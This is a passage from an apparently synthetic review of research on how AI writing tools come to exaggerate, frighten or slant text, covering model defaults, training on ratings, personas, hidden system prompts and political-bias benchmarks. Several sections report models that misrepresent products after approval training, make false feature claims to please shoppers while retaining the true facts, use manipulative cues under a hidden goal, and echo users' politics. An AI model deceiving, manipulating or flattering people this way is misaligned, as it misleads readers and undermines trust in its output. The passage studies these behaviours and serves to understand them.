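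Models are less emotional than people in chat but add emotional words to essays, which may be because the human baselines differ. Popular Reddit comments are probably more heated than a student's draft for a newspaper, so a model could write at the same emotional level in both settings and be less emotional than the comments but more emotional than the draft. In both studies, models used evidence and reasoning more than people did. If that holds for fundraising emails, a model would be unlikely to bring up a threat of death unprompted, unless the conventions of the genre outweigh this tendency.

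### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Summarising allows a cleaner test of exaggeration because researchers can compare the summary with the text the model was given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in total. They checked whether the summaries broadened findings by dropping the limits on who or what a finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

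In one case, the source reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the duration and the other treatments.

The researchers also tested whether telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies would help. The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 percent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

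| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The request backfired for most models, and across all the models that received it, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The effect varied widely between models, raising DeepSeek's rate by 41 points and lowering Claude's by 7. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also used only one wording. A more specific request, such as "keep every limit the authors place on their findings", might work better.

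Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from press officers, who have more reason to oversell a result.

These figures count changes in scope, which are not always errors. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as broadening a claim, even if later research supports the broader version. The models are also one to three years old. The pattern still matters for campaign writing, where a model might turn "a survey of 200 patients found longer waits" into "patients are waiting longer".

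Clinical notes provide a little evidence from daily practice. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the final versions in 62,811 sections. Clinicians did not replace any hedging language in about 90 percent of sections. Where they did, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. This suggests that the drafts were too confident slightly more often than too cautious, at least where clinicians chose to correct them.

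### Training a model to win over an audience

All the experiments above used finished models, so they can show that a default exists but not what produced it. Finding the cause requires changing the training, as *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

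For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or users picked the one they preferred. Another AI model played these audience members, each with a different personality. The researchers then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second method, whose results appear below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI judge checked the texts for several kinds of harmful content.

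| Share of texts flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

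Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. After training, a pitch for a watch case mentioned "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A model that had called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training afterward described the candidate as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

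Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Training for approval made deception more common in most cases, but Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

Even before this training, the judge found populist language in about a quarter of the campaign statements. El and Zou had no human baseline, so the models may just have been writing the way candidates do.

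Simulated audiences may not share the tastes of real ones, so the researchers showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The training had made the pitches more appealing to real readers too, though the test covered only sales.

### Where the defaults come from

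Several researchers suspect that training on human ratings produces persuasive defaults. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model trained to please many people may learn to write whatever convinces most of them, with more emotion and more statistics, much like clickbait. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. Neither team tested its explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, broadened claims less than most of the other new models, but this is only one model, and it differed from the others in many ways besides its stage of development.

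Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran a more direct test, using a shopping assistant rather than a co-writing tool. They compared small Llama models before and after training on user satisfaction ratings. In each scenario the user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant was given about it. When the assistant had no information, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature 20.9 percent of the time before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

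The model seemed to retain the facts after the training. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and used its answer probabilities to estimate what it represented as true. These estimates changed much less than its claims to customers. Rewarding satisfaction had mostly weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers.

Unsupported claims and misleading half-truths also became more common, but the effect was much smaller on political prompts. On those prompts, the largest increase was in weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts say"), which rose by 9.8 percent. Weasel words were also the most common problem in political answers from five larger models, appearing in 36 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to political opinion questions and 83 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. These results, like the neutral essays about money, suggest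 that a model without instructions is more likely to be evasive than alarmist about politics.

The shopping experiment shows that training on ratings can cause exaggeration, but it doesn't show that such training caused the defaults of any commercial model. The researchers rewarded the model for users' immediate satisfaction, before users could discover that a product lacked the feature. The model might have learned something different from raters who could check the facts.

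*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also suggests that preference training does not always make text more persuasive. In its experiment, 835 people read texts on ten divisive political issues, some of them written by one model at successive stages of training. After training on examples of persuasive argument, the model changed readers' attitudes more than before (a standardised effect of 0.30, usually considered small). A further stage of preference training added almost nothing (0.03). The experiment measured readers' attitudes rather than the wording, so the last stage could have made the texts more dramatic without making them more persuasive.

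Training can also push the same habit in opposite directions. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. Its rate fell from 0.49 em dashes per thousand words to zero, while an OpenAI model used 14.03 per thousand. The paper made this before-and-after comparison only for Llama, so we can only infer that OpenAI's training raised the rate. The comparison also concerns punctuation rather than persuasion. Still, it fits the summaries, where Claude models stayed close to their sources and several competitors did not. Such differences between developers would be harder to explain if training on human ratings always encouraged exaggeration.

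Some proposed causes lie outside preference training. Scientists often overgeneralise in their own papers, so a model could pick up the habit from its pretraining text. Models may also treat broad claims as more credible than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated sweeping scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. The researchers suggest this could explain overgeneralised summaries, but they did not test whether the models that gave the highest ratings also wrote the broadest summaries. DeepSeek often defended its high ratings by citing related findings, so in some cases the broad claim may have been reasonable.

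Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, where the software almost always picks the most likely word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. Some of the exaggeration in these summaries therefore depended on a setting that the operator of a writing tool can change without retraining the model.

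A researcher could test whether preference training explains the predictions of deaths in the hospital email by using an open model with published versions from before and after that training. Each version would write the email many times from the same notes, with no request for urgency. If the later version predicted deaths more often, the training between the two versions would be the likely cause. If both did so equally often, the predictions probably came from the model's initial training text or from the notes.

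## What instructions add

To measure what instructions add, researchers keep the model the same and change the prompt. Some prompts explicitly asked for persuasion or manipulation. Others mentioned only a detail, such as the reader's gender, and the framing still changed. Most of the evidence comes from chat, paraphrasing or messages that a model wrote alone, not from co-writing.

### Telling a model to manipulate

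Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of the participants used no AI and read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model's system prompt gave it a hidden goal, such as winning the person's support for police use of live facial recognition.

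Under both "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering", the system prompt gave the model a goal. For explicit steering, the prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For non-explicit steering, it included no instruction to manipulate, and it prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. An AI judge then checked every response in the public policy chats for eight cues, including false urgency and pressure to conform.

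The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering, the more manipulative prompt. That is more than three times the 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, with the same model and topics.

Appeals to fear were among the three most common cues in both conditions, along with appeals to guilt and "othering" (disparaging or blaming an outside group). The totals cover all eight cues, so fear appeals appeared in at most 30.3 percent of responses in one condition and 8.8 percent in the other. The study counted an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated a real danger or made one up. "Families will die waiting" would probably count if nothing in the campaign's notes supported it, but a true statement that the drive to the emergency room will grow to thirty-five minutes would not.

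These rates are per response, and each participant received several. If cues appeared independently in 8.8 percent of responses, about 37 percent of five-response conversations would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in more heated conversations. A fundraising email is a single response but may be much longer than a chat reply, so neither rate applies to it directly.

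The extra cues made little difference to what people did about public policy. About 40 percent of participants under explicit steering signed a petition that matched the model's goal, compared with 39 percent under non-explicit steering and 34 percent of those who read the cards. Explicit steering had a clearer advantage on some measures in finance and health. Participants who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to change their beliefs, but this doesn't show that fear backfires, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. Either way, the amount of money an email raises is weak evidence of whether anyone told the model to frighten people.

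### What the 8.8 percent measures

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the research, describes the two conditions as telling the model to be manipulative and not telling it to. In the second condition, the model still had a hidden goal and argued for one side, but a reader could easily mistake that figure for the model's default. The rate might have been much lower without the goal. The ban on deception may also have lowered it, and a model with the same goal and no ban might have used more cues.

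Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations that come closer to showing the model's default behavior. They had another AI model play the participant, and added a control condition in which they instructed the model being tested simply to help the person reach a decision.

| Instruction to the model (simulated conversations) | Responses with a manipulative cue |
|---|---|
| Pursue a goal, using manipulative cues | 64.5% |
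| Pursue a goal | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | 1.9% |

Most of the cues in the second condition disappeared when the researchers removed the goal. Even the remaining 1.9 percent may be mostly false alarms by the judge.

The first two rates are more than twice as high as those with real participants, probably because simulated people converse differently. The order of the three conditions is therefore more informative than the percentages. King also cautions that behaviour in these laboratory settings may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

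None of the three conditions matches the hospital email. A request for a fundraising email gives the model a persuasive goal, but the worker chose that goal and supporters can see it. Still, the drop from 22.3 to 1.9 percent is some evidence that asking for a fundraising email rather than a plain notice about the closure makes threats more likely.

### Paraphrasing with and without a persona

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) is an earlier study that tested written text instead of chat. The researchers had models rewrite short passages from news, social media teasers, political debates and conversations about charity. They collected 2,697 pairs of an original and a rewrite meant to be either more or less persuasive. Three people compared each pair and chose the text with the more persuasive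 language, rating the difference as marginal (1), moderate (2) or heavy (3). The researchers then trained a scoring model on these ratings and used it to test five language models on 200 new passages.

All five models could make a passage more or less persuasive on request. When the system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant" and the user asked for a paraphrase, they made the language less persuasive on average. Human raters confirmed this for Llama 3, judging its plain paraphrases less persuasive than the originals by an average of 1.13, slightly more than a marginal difference.

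This seems to contradict the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that models add emotional words when they revise students' essays. The difference may come from the choice of texts. Pauli and colleagues chose passages from sources with signs of persuasion, such as clickbait and propaganda, so the models had a lot of persuasive language to remove when they paraphrased. If models write at about the same emotional level everywhere, as the comparison with Reddit comments also suggested, they would make a lurid headline less emotional and a flat essay more emotional. If so, a campaign worker who pasted in an already alarming draft might get back something milder.

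Pauli and colleagues then changed the persona in Llama 3's system prompt and kept the user's request the same. As "a journalist for a tabloid magazine", the model typically made passages more persuasive even when the request was only to paraphrase them. As a journalist for a scientific magazine, it used much less persuasive language. They also tried three politicians, described as extreme right-wing, right-wing and centre-right. The more extreme the persona, the more persuasive the paraphrases were, and only the centre-right politician reduced persuasive language on average.

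The political result concerns how forceful the language sounded, not which side it favoured (instructions to take a side can also conflict with a model's default). The personas did not ask for exaggeration or fear; the model supplied the style it associated with a tabloid journalist or an extreme politician. The experiment shows that the same request can produce a calmer or more forceful passage depending on a sentence the user may never see, although the models are more than two years old and the size of the effect may have changed.

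### Details that change the framing without asking for it

A persona specifies what kind of writer the model should imitate, but even a detail about the reader can change which appeals it uses. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, models used different appeals when paired requests differed only in the reader's gender. When asked to invite a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it could be "a game-changer for our careers" and to a sister that it would be a chance to "spend quality time together".

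The experiment tested 13 models on personal messages and 10 on political arguments. GPT-4o compared each pair of texts on 19 features of persuasive language, such as appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, directness and warmth. It scored each feature from −3 to 3, where a positive score meant that the text for a woman had more of it.

AI judges sometimes favour whichever text they read first, so the judge scored each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If *a* is the score with the woman's text first and *b* the score with the man's text first, both counted in favour of the first text, the combined score is

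(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

Suppose the judge gives the first text an extra point whatever it contains. Then *a* and *b* are both 1, and the combined score is zero, as it should be. If the woman's text really is more emotional, *a* might be 2 and *b* −1, for a combined score of 1.5.

The differences followed familiar stereotypes across the models. Text for women was more emotional, affectionate and polite, and put more weight on relationships, while text for men was more direct and assertive and relied more on logic. The same pattern appeared when the models were asked for a political argument aimed at a female or male audience, such as one for lowering the voting age to 16.

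To compare models, the study averaged each feature's scores over all the requests and added up the absolute values of the 19 averages. By this measure, GPT-5 treated men and women more differently in personal messages than GPT-4.1 did. Random variation alone would make the total greater than zero, because positive and negative averages can't cancel out. The total is useful for ranking models, but the tests on individual features are better evidence that a difference exists.

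The experiment had no version without a stated gender, so it can't show whether "female" made the text more emotional or "male" made it less so. "Emotional" also covers much more than fear, including affection and nostalgia. The judge might share the stereotypes it was looking for, since an opening like "Hey bro" reveals the reader's gender. The study includes checks with other evaluation methods for reasons like this.

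If the campaign worker had asked for a version of the hospital email "for our female donors", the word "female" could have made the email more emotional, even though the worker never asked for emotion. Removing the word would change the result, so the prompt is one cause. But the association between women and emotional appeals came from the model. Switching to another model might not help, because all the models tested showed the pattern.

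Some fundraising software could insert such details automatically from a donor database. The prompt would then mention gender even though the worker had typed nothing about it.

The stated reason for a message also affected its style. In another set of prompt pairs, the user wanted to persuade a friend to come hiking either "because" or "pretending that" they wanted to spend time together. Across the models, the insincere version produced more emotional and playful messages and the sincere version more formal ones, though some models' messages barely changed. A request that hints at manipulation can evidently make the style more emotional even if it doesn't mention style.

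Models sometimes refuse such requests, which limits what an instruction can add. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35 percent of the "pretending that" requests. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 also refused many of the requests for political arguments aimed at men or women, so the experiment tested only 10 models on those. Controversy alone does not seem to trigger refusals. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that four leading models tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics in August 2025, and less often on plainly harmful ones. A model would be very unlikely to refuse a request to make a hospital email more urgent.

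### Prompting compared with further training

Someone who wants more persuasive text can write a better prompt or train the model further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in chats between 76,977 British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. These ratings measure a change in opinion, which may or may not reflect a change in framing.

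The basic prompt was "Be as persuasive as you can". Other prompts named a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective strategy, presenting facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Some strategies, including the moral one, did worse than the basic prompt.

The study's headline compares gains of up to 27 percent from prompting with gains of up to 51 percent from further training. The 27 percent is an average across the experiments, but the 51 percent is the largest gain the researchers found from training. The average effects in points are much closer.

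| Change | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Prompt for facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | +2.29 points |
| Reward model added to two open Llama models | +2.32 points |
| Llama models trained to imitate successful chats | +0.26 points (could be chance) |
| Reward model added to commercial models | +0.63 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 points |

The reward model in this experiment predicted which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The chat model itself didn't change. Choosing replies this way may have helped the commercial models less because their replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

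The last row shows the effect of a developer's own training. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the average gain from the best prompt. A campaign that kept the same prompt could therefore get more persuasive text after a model update. OpenAI did not publish what it had changed, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

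Every model had instructions to persuade, so neither the prompting nor the training results measure what a model does by default. Chatting with GPT-4o also changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and an email is more like the message.

The facts-and-evidence prompt also made some models less accurate, which bears more directly on exaggeration. With that prompt, an AI fact-checker rated 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. That works out to roughly nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about two. The fact-checker's ratings agreed well with those of professional human fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

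The prompt in that condition asked for facts, not falsehoods, but the model apparently produced more claims than it could get right. Peters and Chin-Yee saw something similar when a request for accuracy made many models' summaries broader. A campaign worker who asks for "more hard facts" in the hospital email could get more invented or inflated claims, especially if the notes contain few facts.

The models' persuasiveness mostly rose with the number of claims they made, whether or not the claims were true. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, and may simply have been a by-product of asking for so many claims.

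### Instructions the user never sees

Users who cannot see the operator's system prompt may mistake its effects for the model's own habits. If the prompt asks for a tabloid style, a user who requests a simple paraphrase will get a dramatic one and may reasonably conclude that the model writes that way by default.

People can also fail to notice that a chatbot is following a hidden instruction. In DeepMind's public policy experiments, the system prompt told the model to argue for one side. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them a "balanced and objective perspective". The average was above the midpoint under both non-explicit steering (3.70) and explicit steering (3.50), which was the more manipulative version.

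A hidden instruction can also distort an experiment. In the earlier invented example, model A put fear appeals in 10 percent of emails after a neutral request and in 60 percent after a request for urgency. Suppose a fundraising tool runs on model A and adds "stress what the reader stands to lose" to every request, which raises the two rates to 55 and 65 percent. Someone who tested only the tool would conclude that the model often uses fear appeals by default and that asking for urgency adds only 10 percentage points, although it adds 50 without the hidden instruction.

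The operator can test what the system prompt adds by running the same requests with and without it. An outsider can sometimes approximate this test by sending the requests directly to the developer's model without a system prompt. A large difference between those responses and the tool's would point to the operator's tool, but not necessarily to its system prompt, because the tool may use an older version of the model or different sampling settings.

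In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about baseball. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Users could see that something was wrong with these replies, mainly because the subject had nothing to do with their questions, but only xAI could look up the instruction that caused it. A hidden instruction to stress danger would be much harder to spot in an email about a hospital closure, where a warning about people dying fits the subject and the worker may also have asked for urgency.

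## Political slant when the model's default and the instruction conflict

A campaign may ask a model for an argument that the model would not make by default. The slant of the text then depends on both the model's default and the instruction, but the two effects do not simply add. Suppose one model's articles usually favour a policy and another's usually oppose it. If a user asks each model to oppose the policy, the two articles may be much the same, even though the instruction changed the first model's text far more than the second's.

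### How IssueBench measures slant

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IssueBench* with requests drawn from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to find the messages about politics, grouped these by topic with software, and removed spam and other unusable groups by hand, which left 212 issues.

The writing requests came from the same messages. Four annotators replaced the topic of each request with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes, so one of the 3,916 templates reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Each issue goes into the blank in three wordings, neutral ("AI regulation"), positive ("AI regulation being good") and negative ("AI regulation being bad").

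All the combinations make nearly 2.5 million prompts. The tests used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, for a total of 5,000 texts per model for each issue and wording.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then classified each text as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. "Mostly" means the text takes a side but also mentions something on the other side, which the researchers call hedging. Measured against 500 human labels, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of 0.77 out of 1, or 0.88 if "only" and "mostly" are merged. It almost never confused the two sides, so the results are more reliable on which side a text took than on whether it hedged.

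The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An issue counts towards a row if at least half of the texts about it received that row's label.

| Label of most texts | Neutral wording | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in favour | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Mostly in favour | 55 | 77 | 0 |
| Neutral | 69 | 6 | 0 |
| Mostly against | 20 | 1 | 86 |
| Only against | 24 | 0 | 111 |
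| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No majority | 32 | 33 | 15 |

With the neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues and took a side on 111 of them. The researchers call this default stance bias, because nobody had asked the model to take a side. It was most favourable towards subjects such as cutting carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language, and most negative towards those such as racism and domestic violence. Few people would object to the negative defaults, but only 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, so the model took a side on at least 86 others.

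### When the instruction goes against the default

Distorted stance bias, a consistent failure to take the side the user asked for, was fairly rare. GPT-4o-mini wrote in favour of 167 issues (about 79 percent) when the wording was positive and against 197 (about 93 percent) when it was negative.

Both figures probably understate how well the instructions worked. If 45 percent of the texts on an issue were only in favour and another 45 percent mostly in favour, neither label would reach half, so the issue would count as a failure. The positive wordings also included requests to praise things like murder and white supremacy. If all 25 crime and hate issues were among the failures, the success rate on the rest would be 167 out of 187, or 89 percent.

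Hedging was much more common than outright failure. On 77 issues with the positive wording and 86 with the negative wording, most texts took the requested side but also mentioned a point for the other side. A user who asked for a one-sided article would therefore often get an article that included a concession.

For each issue, the researchers also measured the share of neutral requests that produced a text only in favour and the share of negative requests that produced a text only against. Across issues, the correlation between the two shares was −0.65 for GPT-4o-mini, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no linear relationship. The model tended to write wholly negative texts on request less often for issues it favoured more by default. The 2026 journal version of *IssueBench* adds two newer models and gives a correlation of −0.58 across all ten models.

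The correlation concerns texts that argue only against an issue. On at least 197 issues, most texts took the negative side, so the model's default probably appeared mainly as concessions and seldom as a refusal to argue that side. The crime and hate issues may also account for part of the correlation. A model writes against murder whatever the prompt's wording, so those issues fall at one extreme on both measures. *IssueBench* doesn't report the correlation for contested issues alone.

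### How models from 2026 behave

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in Swedish in July and August 2026, before Sweden's parliamentary election. They used 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voting guides, and 77 of the *IssueBench* templates.

| Model | Proposals with mostly neutral texts by default | Proposals with mostly "only in favour" texts by default | Texts in favour when asked | Texts against when asked |
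|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model | 77 | 2 | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 93.2% | 97.0% |

All six models took the requested side most of the time, and they differed far more in their default slant than in how often they followed the instruction. The older models in *IssueBench* had very similar defaults, so the choice of model may matter more now.

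The success rates look better than those from 2024, but the two studies count success differently. Bruinsma and colleagues counted both "only" and "mostly" as success, and their proposals included nothing like praising murder. They also did not report how often the steered texts hedged, so their results can't show whether a favourable default still leads to more concessions.

The neutrally worded Swedish prompts were also less neutral than those in *IssueBench* because they contained a proposal rather than only a topic. One asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already calls for an argument in favor. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, although some came from the left and others from the right.

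On a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Those positions are on opposite political sides, so the models may have been arguing for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, taking the conservative side both times. Prompt wording can't explain why Grok differed, because every model received the same prompts.

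### One issue worked through

The third legal gender also shows why the effects of default and instruction can't simply be added. Grok responded to the 77 neutral requests with 12 texts in favour (11 of them entirely), 25 neutral texts, 37 against (20 of them entirely) and 3 refusals. Leaving out the refusals, its average score is

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

Suppose a user asks for an article against the proposal, and every model's texts then average −1.9. That number is invented, but it fits the high success rates for negative requests.

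| | Neutral request (measured) | Request to argue against (assumed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | −1.90 | −1.44 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | −1.90 | −2.73 |

The same instruction changes the other models' texts almost twice as much as Grok's, because Grok's default was already closer to the requested position. Adding the other models' change to Grok's default would predict a score of −3.19, which is impossible on a scale that stops at −2. Adding Grok's change to the other models' default would predict −0.61, a mildly negative text, but those models write strongly negative texts when given the instruction.

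If an office publishes an article against a third legal gender that it wrote with Grok, the likely source of the slant depends on the request:

- **The request was neutral.** Grok wrote against the proposal in 37 of 77 cases, so its default is a plausible source. Another model would probably have been more favourable.
- **The request was to argue against the proposal.** Any of the six models would almost certainly have done so. The instruction explains the article's position, and the choice of model explains little of it.

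If the office had instead asked for an article in favour and received one that conceded several objections, Grok's default would be a likely source of the concessions, though the instruction would still explain the article's overall position. The slant of a single text can therefore come partly from the prompt and partly from the model.

These counts come from one text per request, and the requests ranged from speeches to policy briefs. Grok's rate for opinion articles alone could be quite different.

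### Tests by developers and outsiders

Under some political pressure, developers have published their own political-bias tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a July 2025 US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's November 2025 test as part of the same political fight.

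Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models on 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides of a topic, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two responses are similarly thorough, engaged and well supported. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

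Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, so favouritism by the grader is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Differences in system prompts are a bigger problem. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. The operator of a fundraising tool built on Claude may configure it to reflect other values, so the tool might score far below 94.

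An outside test gave much lower scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects from the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They used AI to rate how similar the rhetoric was in each pair and, separately, how helpful the responses were.

| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
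|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These percentages are average scores on a three-point scale, so a score of 38 percent does not mean that 38 percent of the pairs were free of bias. The judge looked for 38 specific techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. A pair of essays could be equally long and well argued, as Anthropic's test requires, and still lose points here for a difference in tone.

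In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Each response looks reasonable on its own, so differences like this are hard to see without comparing the two.

Further training can reduce the differences. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced and helpful answers. Its score for similar rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. A model's slant under instruction therefore depends partly on training choices that its developer could change.

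### Loaded wording and the user's own politics

Users often reveal which political side they are on without asking the model to take it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests this with chat questions rather than writing tasks. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, one question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another begins "Our country is being invaded".

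The models stayed close to OpenAI's standard of objectivity on neutral and slightly slanted questions, and showed moderate bias on charged ones. This bias was often escalation, meaning that the model repeated and strengthened the user's slant. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, but the questions may not have been equally provocative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers, and GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models.

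OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a campaign's drafts would show bias.

Escalation is hard to attribute to one source. If a campaign worker types "they're leaving our families to die, write something about it", the prompt is already alarming, but a model that escalates would write an email more alarming than the prompt.

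A statement of the user's politics can change a model's answers substantially, even without charged language. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77 percent of the questions. Putting the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before the question lowered that share to 14–43 percent. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93 percent.

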